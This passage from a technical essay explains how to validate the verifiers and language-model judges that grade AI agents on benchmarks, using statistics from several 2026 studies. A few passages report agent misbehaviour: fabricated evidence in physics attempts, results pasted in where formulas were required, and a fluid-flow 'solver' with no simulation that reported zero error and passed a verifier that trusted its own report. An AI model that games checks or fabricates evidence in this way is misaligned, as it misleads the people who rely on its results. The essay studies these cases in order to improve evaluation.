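Hidden cases can be mislabelled too, so Yin and colleagues audited both their cases and the verifiers that came with the original benchmarks. They discarded 45 of the initial 267 tasks. Five of these had answer keys that conflicted with the task's own rules on default values, a mistake similar to the one in Qwen3.7 Plus's verifier. Another 35 had the opposite fault, because the original program counted skipped tests as passed.

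The audit has six checks. One is mutation testing, with the original verifier as the program and the hidden cases as its tests. Another uses three evaluators that are obviously bad and asks whether the cases expose them:

| Trivial evaluator | Exposed by |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Wrong solutions |
| Rejects everything | Any correct solution, including the reference |
| Accepts only the reference | Valid solutions that differ from the reference |

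A test set of reference solutions and wrong solutions would expose the first two but give the third a perfect score. On VerifierBench, an evaluator that looked for an exact copy of the reference would accept only 222 of the 1,566 valid cases (14%).

An evaluator that ignores formatting but recognises only the reference's way of solving the task could accept the 222 reference solutions and all 840 cosmetic variants, which is 1,062 of the 1,566 valid cases. Kimi K3's verifiers, which had the highest acceptance rate of the 19 models, accepted 1,069. Only the other 504 cases, the valid alternatives, test whether an evaluator accepts other correct methods, so a tester should report the acceptance rate on them separately.

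The alternatives also have to differ in substance. The four valid patches in the Django task are a reference repair and three surface variants of it. All four change the same file, so a verifier that required changes to that file would have passed them.

### What a reference solution does to a judge

A language-model judge has no fixed list of conditions, so in principle it can accept any correct solution. But if the prompt includes a reference solution, the judge may use it as a template.

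Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured this effect with 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model that gets many of the questions wrong. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark counted as correct.

Five models then marked the same answers when given no solution, the correct solution and a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five judges, made the false solutions by changing the correct answer in a simple way, such as doubling the main value, shifting it by a factor of ten or reversing a sign. The table gives the average marking error as a share of the marks available. The error of the individual human markers was 0.051.

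| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution | Break-even share of false solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |
| Mean of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 19% |

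A correct solution reduced the error of every judge, and a false one at least doubled it in nearly every case. The last column is a calculation from these figures. If a share *p* of the reference solutions is false, the expected error is (1 − *p*) times the error with a correct solution plus *p* times the error with a false one. This equals the error with no solution when

*p* = (error with none − error with correct) / (error with false − error with correct)

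Reference solutions therefore reduced the error of the combined mark as long as fewer than about 19% of them were false, which should be true of most benchmarks. Correct solutions helped Grok 4.1 so little that the benefit would disappear if even 4% of the solutions were false. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because real mistakes in a reference are often subtler than a doubled value.

When the judges were given false solutions, many of their marking errors fell between 0.8 and 1.0. Most of these errors were on correct answers that received almost no marks because they didn't match the false solution. Only some correct answers were affected, and the combined marks still ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the human markers did, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 when the judges had no solution. Yeadon and colleagues also describe five longer questions on which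 all five judges gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

The benefit of a correct solution was also uneven. The judges used it to find mistakes, but it did not help them recognise correct work. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the error of the combined mark was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. The overall averages imply that the error on the remaining answers fell from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

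The most extreme disagreements follow the same pattern. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, and zero to nine answers that the markers had given full marks. With the correct solution, the number of wrong answers given full marks fell from 13 to two, but the number of full-mark answers given zero rose from nine to 12. An increase of three is too small to prove much on its own.

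Many of the correct answers that the judges rejected were to questions with more than one acceptable answer. One question asks how much longer a 100-metre football field is than a 100-yard one. The textbook gives 9.4 yards, and the judges gave no marks for 9.361, which is more precise. Other questions ask for a rough estimate, such as how many books fit in a library, and many answers are reasonable. A reference solution gives one value but not the range that a marker should accept.

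The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the solution from that of the instructions. Whenever the prompt included a solution, correct or false, it also included instructions to compare the answer with that solution and be strict, but to give credit for a different method that was clearly correct. Zhang and Li's judges improved greatly once they were instructed that matching the reference was not enough. The judges in this experiment also had to return a mark without first writing out their reasoning. A judge that solved the problem itself before marking might be much harder to mislead.

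### Judging proofs without a final value to match

The difficulty is more general with proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs, with instructions to give full credit to any complete proof, even one that used a different approach from the reference solution. Seven judges graded the same proofs using a rubric for each problem.

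The judges wrongly passed far more proofs than they wrongly failed. DeepSeek-V3 was the harshest, failing 12.3% of the proofs the experts had passed, but it also passed 39.6% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the failed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Rejecting valid alternatives is therefore not the main problem for judges of proofs, at least among these models.

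Whether the judges were too generous or too harsh depended on the subject. In combinatorics, they tended to be too generous. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs lower than the experts did, by 0.14 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the lower scores to steps that the proofs leave out. An expert accepts a standard calculation without seeing every line, but the judges deducted marks from correct proofs because the derivation was not explicit.

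A rubric can also favour one method. For a problem about finding a path through a graph, the rubric describes a full-mark answer as an inductive argument and specifies the sets that the proof should define, "or equivalent structures". A judge that receives a proof by another method has to work out whether it is equivalent, which is much harder than comparing it with the description. However, some evidence suggests that judges don't follow rubrics that closely. When GPT-5.2 Pro was given a second set of rubrics, which penalised advanced theorems that a student on the course would not be expected to use, the correlation between its scores and the experts' only changed from 0.69 to 0.67. This eases the worry that a judge treats the rubric as a template, but it is a concern if the course does forbid those theorems.

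### Checking an evaluator with alternative solutions

An evaluator's author can use a reference solution without requiring other solutions to resemble it. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) does this for 1,301 engineering tasks, such as designing a mechanical part or simulating the load on it. Experts built a reference solution for each task to confirm that the task was solvable and to calibrate the verifier. The verifier opens the submitted files and checks the required properties, such as dimensions, connections and simulated forces. Numerical values may vary within a tolerance set for the task, and any submission that meets the requirements passes.

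The verifiers still restrict how an agent works, but only when the task requires it. For example, if a task tests whether an agent can use a program's graphical interface, the verifier tries to detect agents that used a script instead.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the verifiers accept solutions that differ from the reference. The task authors labelled each submission based on the requirements before running the verifier, and a second person checked the labels.

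| Submissions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 96 | 96 |
| Solutions from an alternative simulation program | 80 | 80 |
| Alternative designs for a lightweight part | 5 | 5 |
| Empty submissions | 21 | 0 |
| Reports of results without the required files | 21 | 0 |

The agents in VerifierBench left out this kind of test. Accepting all 85 alternatives is a good result, but they cover only a small part of the benchmark. The 80 solutions all concern a choice between two simulation programs, Abaqus and ANSYS, and the five designs come from a single kind of task in FreeCAD. EngiWorld includes 26 programs, and a verifier for a building model or a circuit board could still contain an unnecessary condition. The 96 reference solutions passed only after review and repair, so they show that the repairs worked but not how often the first versions were wrong.

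The defective submissions are so easy to reject that they don't show whether the verifiers are strict enough. A program that accepted any submission containing the required files would get all 223 cases right. The 85 alternatives would be much stronger evidence if the defective submissions included some that were complete and plausible but missed one requirement, such as a design with a part slightly too thin to carry its load.

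## Using real agent attempts as test cases

A tester can let agents attempt the tasks and keep whatever they produce as test cases. This can yield more convincing failures than EngiWorld's defective submissions, because some attempts will be complete and plausible but wrong. Others may be valid alternatives that no tester would have thought of. Experts have to label the attempts, since nobody knows in advance which are correct.

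### Faults that nobody planned

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research. The agent gets a short brief, like one from a supervisor at the start of a project, and has to deliver numerical results and a paper. A verifier checks the numbers, and a judge applies the task author's rubric to the paper and the agent's log. An attempt succeeds if it passes every test and meets every essential criterion. Physicists then read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, three per task, and recorded what went wrong.

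Testers inject an error to break a single requirement, but real attempts often break several. For one attempt at an astrophysics task, reviewers recorded six kinds of fault, including fabricated evidence, wrong physics and weak use of the literature. They also found that the grading depended on a level of precision that the task did not specify. A judge that failed the attempt only for lacking that precision would have reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Labels for real attempts are therefore more useful if they cover each criterion separately.

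Other attempts are sound but incomplete. On a task about glass, the instructions required a comparison of two models, and all three attempts left it out despite passing every numerical test.

Attempts can also get the right numbers by the wrong method. One task asked for a general derivation of a model for layered materials. The attempts passed every numerical test, but mostly by using a symmetry argument too specialised for this class of models. In a cosmology task, the agents' programs were meant to measure a characteristic distance in the distribution of galaxies. They always returned a precise value, even for data that contained no such feature.

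The most common weakness was a lack of rigour, which the reviewers found in 48% of the 143 failed attempts. Typically, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check passed. Such errors are hard for a judge to catch because the paper includes evidence that the result is right, which injected errors rarely have.

### From attempts to labelled cases

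The tester first has to choose the agents, preferably across a range of ability. Weak agents' errors can be easy to spot. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a software benchmark in which a program written by Claude Haiku 4.5 output a volume of −598.60 when the reference was 598.997. Any evaluator should catch a negative volume. Stronger agents produce more of the correct attempts, and their errors are likely to be subtler.

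*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) used ten agents on MiniWeb, a set of 65 simulated websites, with success rates from 25.5% to 54.7%. For their banking tasks, Dücker and colleagues took half of the attempts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from GLM-5, so that the labels would not reflect one agent's typical failures.

Attempts at the same task tend to share faults, so they add less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. You et al. report a pass rate of 27.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in their study. Treating all 168 of its attempts as independent gives a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points, but grouping the three attempts at each task raises it to 9.5 points.

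Generating attempts costs less than labelling them. The 24 attempts in the banking dataset cost $14.36 in total to generate, while two bankers each had to judge 2,464 criteria. Labellers need to see the task and everything the agent produced, but they should not see the evaluator's verdict, because it might influence their labels and make the evaluator appear more accurate than it is.

Ideally, at least two people label each case independently. When they disagree, they can discuss the case until they agree, or a senior reviewer can decide, as in the banking study. Discussion is simpler, but a confident labeller may persuade a colleague to give up a correct label. In either case, the tester should keep the original labels, because they show how often competent people disagree.

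Finally, the labeller records whether a correct attempt follows the reference's approach or another one, so that the tester knows which cases are valid alternatives. Hadhoud and colleagues had a medal-winning competitive programmer record technique separately from correctness for 22 explanations of algorithms, which two models had written for 11 contest problems. The technique matched the reference in 13 of the 22, but some explanations with a different technique were correct, and at least one with the same technique was wrong.

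Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built *AgentRewardBench*, an early collection of real agent attempts, to test judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 attempts by four models at 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. A second expert labelled one model's attempts on one benchmark, and the two labels agreed 89.3% of the time.

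The benchmarks' own verifiers accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts, which made the agents look much less capable than they were. The 12 judges had the opposite problem, and about 30% of the attempts that even the most precise judge accepted had failed. These judges used models that are now old, but the collection showed that a benchmark's official verifier can be a poor standard for testing a judge.

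Later collections cover more complex work and label it in more detail. The banking dataset includes spreadsheets and slide decks and has a label for every criterion. Yen and colleagues had experts annotate agents' financial workbooks. The MiniWeb audit is much smaller, with 120 attempts, but Pham-Dinh and colleagues chose them to reveal as many errors as possible.

### Sampling disagreements between evaluators

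Two evaluators grade every attempt on MiniWeb. A set of verifiers checks the log of requests to the websites, and a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reads a rubric, the same log and screenshots. If one passes an attempt and the other fails it, one of them must be wrong, and an expert who reads the disagreement can tell which.

The evaluators disagreed on 268 of 3,759 attempts, or 7%. A random sample of 120 would contain only about nine of these, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues drew half of their sample from the disagreements. A labeller who could not see either verdict then passed or failed each step of the task:

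| Verdicts | All attempts | Sampled | Judge right | Verifiers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the verifiers pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

In the sample, the judge was right on 98 of 120 attempts (82%) and the verifiers on 78 (65%). Neither figure is an estimate of accuracy on all attempts, because half of the sample comes from the 7% on which one evaluator is certain to be wrong. To correct for this, the tester calculates the accuracy in each row and weights it by the row's share of all attempts. For the judge, this gives

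(1,235 × 30/30 + 2,256 × 27/30 + 187 × 34/36 + 81 × 7/24) / 3,759 ≈ 92.2%

The same calculation gives 88.9% for the verifiers. The published counts in the last row contain a small error, since exactly one evaluator can be right on each of those 24 attempts but the counts add up to 26. Correcting either count would lower that evaluator's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

In the second row, both evaluators wrongly failed three of the 30 attempts, which corresponds to about 226 of the 2,256 attempts in that group. By this estimate, roughly three quarters of the judge's errors and half of the verifiers' errors are on attempts where the two agreed, so an expert who read only disagreements would have missed them.

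Three errors in 30 is also consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. Because this is by far the largest group, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy, which has a 95% interval from 84.5% to 98.1%. Reading more disagreements would find more faults but barely narrow that interval. To get a precise error rate, the labeller would do better to read more attempts that both evaluators failed.

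In the weighted counts, most of the errors were wrong rejections. The judge wrongly rejected about 280 attempts and wrongly accepted about 10, while the verifiers wrongly rejected about 400 and wrongly accepted about 17. The number of wrong acceptances may be higher, because finding no errors among 30 attempts that both evaluators passed does not rule out an error rate of up to about 10% in that group.

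Pham-Dinh and colleagues had also tested both evaluators on 549 constructed cases. These were 183 recordings of people completing a task, the same recordings cut off before the last required step, and empty attempts. The verifiers were right on 98.9% of the cases and the judge on 98.2%. But the researchers had first excluded 119 recordings that the verifiers rejected, so the test could not reveal the verifiers' main weakness on real attempts, which was rejecting correct ones.

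Reading the attempts also led the researchers to repair eight tasks that had a faulty check or an unnecessary requirement. In one, the verifier had passed an agent that joined a meeting without entering the passcode.

### The same F1 from a lenient and a strict judge

The banking dataset, BankerVerifierBench, shows why error counts should accompany any summary score. It covers 24 tasks, each with one attempt and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria. Dücker and colleagues ran their judge, Gandalf, on the whole dataset three times with each of several models. These are the average counts per run for two of them, with the GPT-6.1-Sol counts worked out from the reported changes:

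| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 1,521.7 | 1,366.7 |
| Over-acceptances | 114.7 | 22.4 |
| Over-rejections | 111.3 | 266.3 |
| Correct rejections | 716.3 | 808.6 |
| F1 on unmet criteria | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Share of criteria accepted | 66.4% | 56.4% |

Over-acceptances fell by 92.3 (95% interval 71 to 116) and over-rejections rose by 155.0 (109 to 200). Both changes are far too large to be chance, but the interval for the difference in F1, from −0.044 to 0.013, includes zero.

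The F1 formula uses only the sum of the two kinds of error, so an increase in one can hide a decrease in the other. Here the sum rose by 62.7, but 92.3 more correct rejections partly offset the effect on F1. Balanced accuracy moved slightly in the opposite direction from F1.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the judge's errors almost cancel out, so it accepts about the same share of criteria as the bankers did (66.3%). With GPT-6.1-Sol, its share is ten percentage points too low. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore the better choice for a benchmark that reports this share as the agents' score, but the stricter GPT-6.1-Sol version may be safer for training, where wrongly accepting criteria can do more harm.

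A judge's accuracy can also depend on the type of work. The researchers collected a second dataset, OpenClaw, with 396 criteria from 24 personal tasks such as managing a calendar or contacting people. Archipelago, the judge that reads text extracted from the changed files, erred on 10.3% of the banking criteria, close to Gandalf's 9.2%. On OpenClaw it erred on 21.8%, compared with Gandalf's 5.3%. The researchers suggest that extracted text captures a spreadsheet's contents fairly well but may not show what an agent did in other applications, such as whether it sent a message.

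Both datasets contain only one attempt per task, so they cannot show how much the error rates depend on the agent. OpenClaw is also not public, so other researchers cannot check its labels.

### What researchers found by reading failures

A failed attempt may mean the evaluator is wrong. Liu and colleagues learned this while building ReviveBench, in which agents either repair old scientific software or write new programs from public specifications, such as an accounting system or a circuit simulator. Hidden verifiers grade the results. The researchers found 28 defects in these verifiers and the material around them, of which 24 caused correct work to fail and two let wrong work pass. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

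Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference turned out to use a scale factor that the specification never defined. Programs written separately are unlikely to make identical mistakes, so agreement among them is a good reason to check the reference.

Agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, though. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that created the test case had repaired a self-crossing outline before measuring the shape, but the grading process had not, so the two were measuring different things.

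The researchers found other defects by solving every case with the method in the specification and measuring how accurate the result was. Four of the verifiers' tolerances were too tight for the prescribed methods to meet, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly could still have failed. Running the reference solution through the verifier had not revealed this, because that test shows only that the reference passes.

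The two over-acceptances had different causes. The first was a 90% pass mark on circuit designs, which let a program pass with 12 of 13 designs correct even though the verifier had proved the other one wrong. The second occurred on a task to simulate fluid flow. A 134-line program with no simulation in it used formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of zero, and the verifier relied on the program's own report. The program passed every check after the researchers renamed one output field. They then withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed that a model could write a real solver.

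These counts are not error rates. The ratio of 24 to two may partly reflect which results people choose to investigate, since they are more likely to look closely at a surprising failure than at a pass.

The FrontierPhysics review covered passes as well as failures. Each task's author examined GPT-6 Astra's three attempts and explained the failures. Reviewers from a team of six physicists then checked these explanations against the logs and files. They concluded that nine of the 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. Eight of these failures were due to flaws in the task's design, such as unclear instructions or an overly strict tolerance. One task, for example, asked for such a large grid that a correct calculation ended in a run-time error. In the ninth, text-recognition software had dropped the minus sign from a correct energy value.

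Correcting the nine errors in 168 attempts raises the number of successes from 25 to 34 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. If all 25 original passes were right, the evaluators had rejected more than a quarter of the correct attempts. When success is rare, a small number of wrong rejections can make an agent look much less capable than it is. After repairing the tasks and rerunning or regrading the affected attempts, You and colleagues measured a pass rate of 19.6%, close to the corrected figure.

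### When experts anchor on the reference or disagree

Like a judge, experts can wrongly reject a solution because it differs from the one they know. The FrontierPhysics review was vulnerable to this because the task authors had a particular solution in mind, knew the verdicts and had to explain why the agent failed. The second reviewers started from those explanations. Some valid alternatives may still be counted as failures, which would make nine too low.

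The MiniWeb audit hid the verdict so that it couldn't influence the label. Hadhoud and colleagues hid the agent's identity to prevent bias from a model's reputation, but their expert still saw the reference solution and could have been biased towards it.

The contest's official tests provide some evidence that the expert did not reject valid solutions for differing from the reference. Each model had turned its explanation into a program, and the tests accept any program that gives the right output within the limits. If the expert had rejected valid alternatives, some of the programs based on explanations marked incorrect should have passed, but none of the seven did. Of the 15 programs based on explanations marked correct, 12 passed, two were too slow and one crashed. This is a small sample from one expert, but it suggests that a skilled labeller can use a reference without requiring other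 solutions to resemble it.

Having two people label each attempt shows where they disagree, but it can't reveal a bias they share. If both have studied the same reference, they may reject the same valid alternative, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable. A tester could give the reference to only one of them and examine the cases where their labels differ. An executable check that doesn't depend on the reference's method, like the contest tests, is even better when available.

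Disagreement between the bankers also makes small differences between evaluators less reliable. The two bankers disagreed on about 195 criteria, and the senior reviewer's decisions on these affect every error count. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash made 226 errors per run, so a difference of a few dozen errors between judges could depend on those decisions. GPT-6.1-Sol's strictness is visible without labels, because it accepted 247 fewer criteria. The labels are needed only to show that 155 of those criteria were actually met.

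In the MiniWeb audit, a second person labelled all 120 attempts. The two labellers agreed on 93.2% of the 111 attempts where neither was unsure, and the judge matched the first labeller on an estimated 92.2% of all attempts. The judge therefore agreed with the first labeller about as often as the second labeller did, so it would be hard to tell from labels of this quality whether a newer judge was better.

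## Testing the same judge on synthetic errors and on real attempts

A judge can do well on injected errors and badly on real attempts, or the reverse, so it helps to run both tests on the same judge. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) ran both on the judge that grades financial workbooks in *WorkstreamBench*, a benchmark they released in May 2026 and later renamed MBABench.

The judge reads the submission and the reference solution as text. When it marks a criterion as failed, it lists each mistake and its location. For example, it failed one attempt on the hardcoding criterion because the agent had typed the year and month headings by hand, so they would not update if a user changed the model's start date.

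The researchers made the synthetic cases by injecting errors into reference workbooks, with each error aimed at one criterion. None of these cases is a valid alternative to the reference, because apart from the errors they keep its sheets, layout and method. Only the agent attempts can depart from the reference's structure. Yen and colleagues specify that an attempt should pass whenever it satisfies the rubric, however much it differs from the reference.

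Large departures from the reference workbook are likely, since the median one has four sheets and more than 900 function calls. Some of the tasks come from ModelOff, a former financial modelling competition. Competitors wrote the reference solutions for these tasks, so each solution reflects one contestant's approach.

Even a small worksheet can have several good layouts. It can reach net income by subtracting costs from revenue or by scaling up the profit on one unit. Yen and colleagues count both layouts as correct, but not a third that gives the same figures in no logical order. A judge that accepted only layouts matching the reference would reject at least one of the good ones.

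### Fifty of 54 errors caught

In the published verdicts, the judge caught 50 of the 54 errors injected across seven tasks. It caught all 11 accuracy errors, 20 of 22 formula errors and 19 of 21 formatting errors.

The synthetic results include the judge's verdicts only on the criteria that the researchers broke, not on those that the edited workbooks still met. A judge that failed everything would have caught all 54 errors, so this half of the study measures over-acceptance but not over-rejection.

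The attempts can reveal both. Three agents (Claude on the web, Claude in Excel and ChatGPT in Excel) each attempted eight tasks, including the seven with injected errors. Experts labelled the 24 workbooks on 17 criteria, producing 408 annotations. The judge matched 374 of them, for an accuracy of 0.92, a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.85.

These three figures show roughly how many of the 34 wrong verdicts were missed violations and how many were met criteria that the judge failed. If violations are the positive class, as in the team's later work, the attempts contained 115 to 132 violations, and the judge missed 19% to 24% of them. It wrongly failed at most about 4% of the criteria that the attempts met.

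The judge missed 7% of the injected errors (4 of 54) and roughly a fifth of the real ones. This difference is easy to overlook because the headline figures, 93% of injected errors caught and 92% accuracy on attempts, are almost the same. The accuracy is high mainly because the attempts met most of the criteria and the judge rarely marked a met criterion as unmet. The injected-error result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 18%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

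### The two tests by criterion

Comparing the same criteria across the two tests gives a more mixed picture:

| Criterion | Injected errors caught | Wrong verdicts on 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Final calculations | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Starting values | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Task completed | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Number sign | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Readable logic | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| Edge cases, such as division by zero | 7 of 7 | 1 |
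| Hardcoded values | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| Ranges | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Absolute references | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Sheet structure | none injected | 3 |
| Readability of the sheet | 4 of 4 | 8 |
| Colour scheme | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Number notation | 6 of 6 | 4 |
| Alignment | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| Font | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Borders | 2 of 2 | 5 |
| Output presentation | none injected | 0 |
| All | 50 of 54 | 34 of 408 |

An absolute reference, such as `$B$1`, keeps pointing to the same cell when someone copies the formula. The judge missed both injected absolute-reference errors but made no mistakes on that criterion when it graded real attempts. On readability, it caught all four injected errors but got a third of its verdicts on real attempts wrong.

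In both patterns, the two sets of results are compatible. A judge that never checks absolute references would miss every injected error and still be right about every attempt if the agents had anchored their references properly. An attempt can only test whether a judge catches a fault if the agent committed that fault. For readability, a judge that catches four deliberate faults may still disagree with an expert about whether a somewhat hard-to-read workbook is acceptable.

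The samples are too small to support much more than that. A judge that misses both of two errors could catch as many as 84% of such errors in the long run (95% interval), and one that catches four out of four could catch as few as 40%. For the real attempts, no mistakes in 24 verdicts is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, and eight mistakes in 24 with a rate of 16% to 55%. A striking contrast is also easy to find among 15 criteria after seeing the results.

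The 24 verdicts on a criterion aren't independent either. Three of the eight mistakes on readability come from one task, where the judge was wrong about all three agents' workbooks. Across all criteria, the judge made seven mistakes in 51 verdicts on one task and none in 51 on another. A different choice of eight tasks could have changed the figures considerably.

The synthetic test also leaves out sheet structure, the criterion on which valid alternatives matter most. The judge got three of 24 sheet-structure verdicts wrong on real attempts. Testing this criterion properly would have required some copies of the reference rearranged into another sensible order and others rearranged badly.

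The labels also don't record which attempts took a different approach from the reference, so there is no acceptance rate for valid alternatives. Comparing agents is a rough substitute. Yen and colleagues' review of the agents' work notes that Claude on the web often mirrors the reference's structure, while ChatGPT in Excel tends to leave out the intermediate steps. The judge was wrong on 9 of 136 verdicts for Claude on the web, 12 for Claude in Excel and 13 for ChatGPT in Excel. One would expect this order if departures from the reference confused the judge, but chance could easily produce differences this small.

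### Wrong workbooks with the right numbers

The judge failed the workbook that added up the wrong four quarters of earnings, even though it noticed that the answers were "coincidentally unaffected". It also failed the trading simulation with pasted-in results.

The two verdicts rule out a judge that only checks whether the numbers match the reference, but not one that checks whether the formulas match. The first attempt has a shifted range where the reference has the correct one, and the second has plain numbers where the reference has formulas, so a judge that treated every difference in the formulas as a mistake would also have failed both workbooks. Testing the judge on a workbook whose formulas differ from the reference but are still correct would show whether it recognizes correct formulas or only matching ones.

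In another case, the judge had to consider how a person would use the sheet. An agent had frozen only the title at the top so that it would stay visible during scrolling, but the dates and quarter labels in rows 4 to 9 still scrolled out of view. A check for frozen rows would have passed the workbook, but the judge failed it on readability and recommended freezing the sheet at row 9 or below.

Yen and colleagues picked these cases as notable successes, so the cases illustrate what the judge can do but don't show how often it succeeds. On the 24 labelled attempts, the judge was wrong about hardcoding three times and about readability eight times.

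### The judge with tools and the judge without

The judge ordinarily reads the whole workbook in a single pass. If the workbook's text version exceeds two million characters, it is too large for a single prompt, so the judge works as an agent and retrieves sheets, formulas and formatting as it needs them. The agent judged 13 of the 24 labelled attempts, and the single-pass judge handled the other 11.

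| | Single pass | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 187 | 221 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The single-pass judge has the higher accuracy but does worse on the other two measures. The same kind of calculation as before explains why. In the single-pass group, only about 33 of the 187 criteria were violated, so a judge that passed everything would have had an accuracy of about 0.82. The single-pass judge missed 11 or 12 of those violations, about a third, and wrongly failed at most one criterion. In the group graded by the judge with tools, around 40% of the criteria were violated, and the judge missed between 13% and 21% of those violations.

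Tools may well help a judge find faults, since a judge that looks up individual cells is less likely to skim over them. But this comparison doesn't establish that, because the two versions graded different workbooks, and the faults in a very large workbook may be more numerous and more obvious. With only 33 violations, the single-pass judge's miss rate could also be anywhere from about 18% to 52%. Running both versions on the same attempts would settle whether tools help, at least for workbooks small enough for a single pass.

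### A clean and a faulty example for each criterion

MBABench-2.0, which Poeltl and colleagues released in October 2026, repeats the comparison with a new judge and fixes the main gap in the first synthetic test by including correct work. The judge, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, can read any part of the submission, the reference solution and the starting workbook. It grades 109 of the 129 criteria, and programs check the other 20.

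For each of the 109 criteria, the researchers made a pair of workbooks, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. For the first, they took the task's reference solution and edited it, if needed, until it clearly met the criterion. Many reference solutions needed editing because their authors had built them to supply correct answers, not all the documentation and formatting that the rubric requires. The task's author then copied the workbook and edited the copy by hand to violate the criterion. The violation had to be indisputable, but not so obvious that the judge could find it without inspecting the workbook.

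The judge graded each of the 218 workbooks three times, giving 654 verdicts. For the second test, experts graded 12 attempts by four agents of differing ability, viewing each workbook next to the reference solution. The researchers then compared the experts' grades with the judge's verdicts.

| | Constructed examples | Agent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Over-rejection | 0.31% | 1.82% |
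| Over-acceptance | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.2% | 93.5% |

The last row is calculated from the two error rates. Balanced accuracy falls by almost five points between the tests, but accuracy falls by less than two because the attempts met about four fifths of their criteria, and the judge is better at recognising met criteria than unmet ones.

According to the published figures, the judge was right in all three runs on 207 of the 218 constructed examples and in at least two runs on 217. Its 12 mistakes therefore included one on each of ten examples and two on an eleventh, so it rarely repeated a mistake on the same example. Only one of the 12 was on a clean example, so a majority vote over three runs would have been right about all 109 clean examples and 108 of the 109 faulty ones.

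On the real attempts, the judge over-rejected 17 of about 936 criteria that were met and over-accepted 24 of about 216 that were violated. It missed real violations about three times as often as constructed ones. It also over-rejected nearly six times as often on the real attempts, but that ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single mistake among the constructed examples.

The two tests differ in more than the origin of the faults. The judge graded each constructed example only on the criterion the researchers had built it for, but it graded each real attempt on every applicable criterion in one conversation, which gives it more chances to overlook something. The researchers also refined the judge's set-up after initial validation runs and added notes to criteria it had misread. If those runs used the same examples, the 3.4% probably makes the judge look somewhat more accurate than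 it is. Finally, a constructed example differs little from the reference, which the judge can open, so comparing the two files would often reveal the fault.

Neither test provides much evidence about individual criteria, although the researchers designed the rubric partly to make each one testable. Each criterion has one synthetic faulty example, graded three times, and about two violations on average across all the real attempts. A judge could miss most violations of a particular criterion and still pass this validation.

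Poeltl and colleagues also had a stronger and more expensive model, Fable 5.1, regrade 303 attempts. In 60% of the disagreements, Fable 5.1 found a violation that the original judge did not, and its scores were 1.91 points lower on average. These results are consistent with the original judge missing real violations, but without expert labels nobody knows how many of the additional violations were genuine.

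### The chance that a perfect workbook passes

Small error rates matter more when a single result depends on many verdicts. With an over-rejection rate of 1.82% on each of 109 criteria, the judge will wrongly flag about two criteria in a perfect workbook. If one flag were enough to fail the workbook, its chance of passing would be only 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or 13.5%.

The benchmark therefore tolerates some violations. A workbook passes if all its final answers are correct and the number of violations stays within a limit for each of four levels of importance. To find the probability that a perfect workbook passes, suppose that the judge grades *N* criteria at some level, wrongly flags each with probability *r*, and the rule allows *k* violations. The number of wrong flags then follows a binomial distribution:

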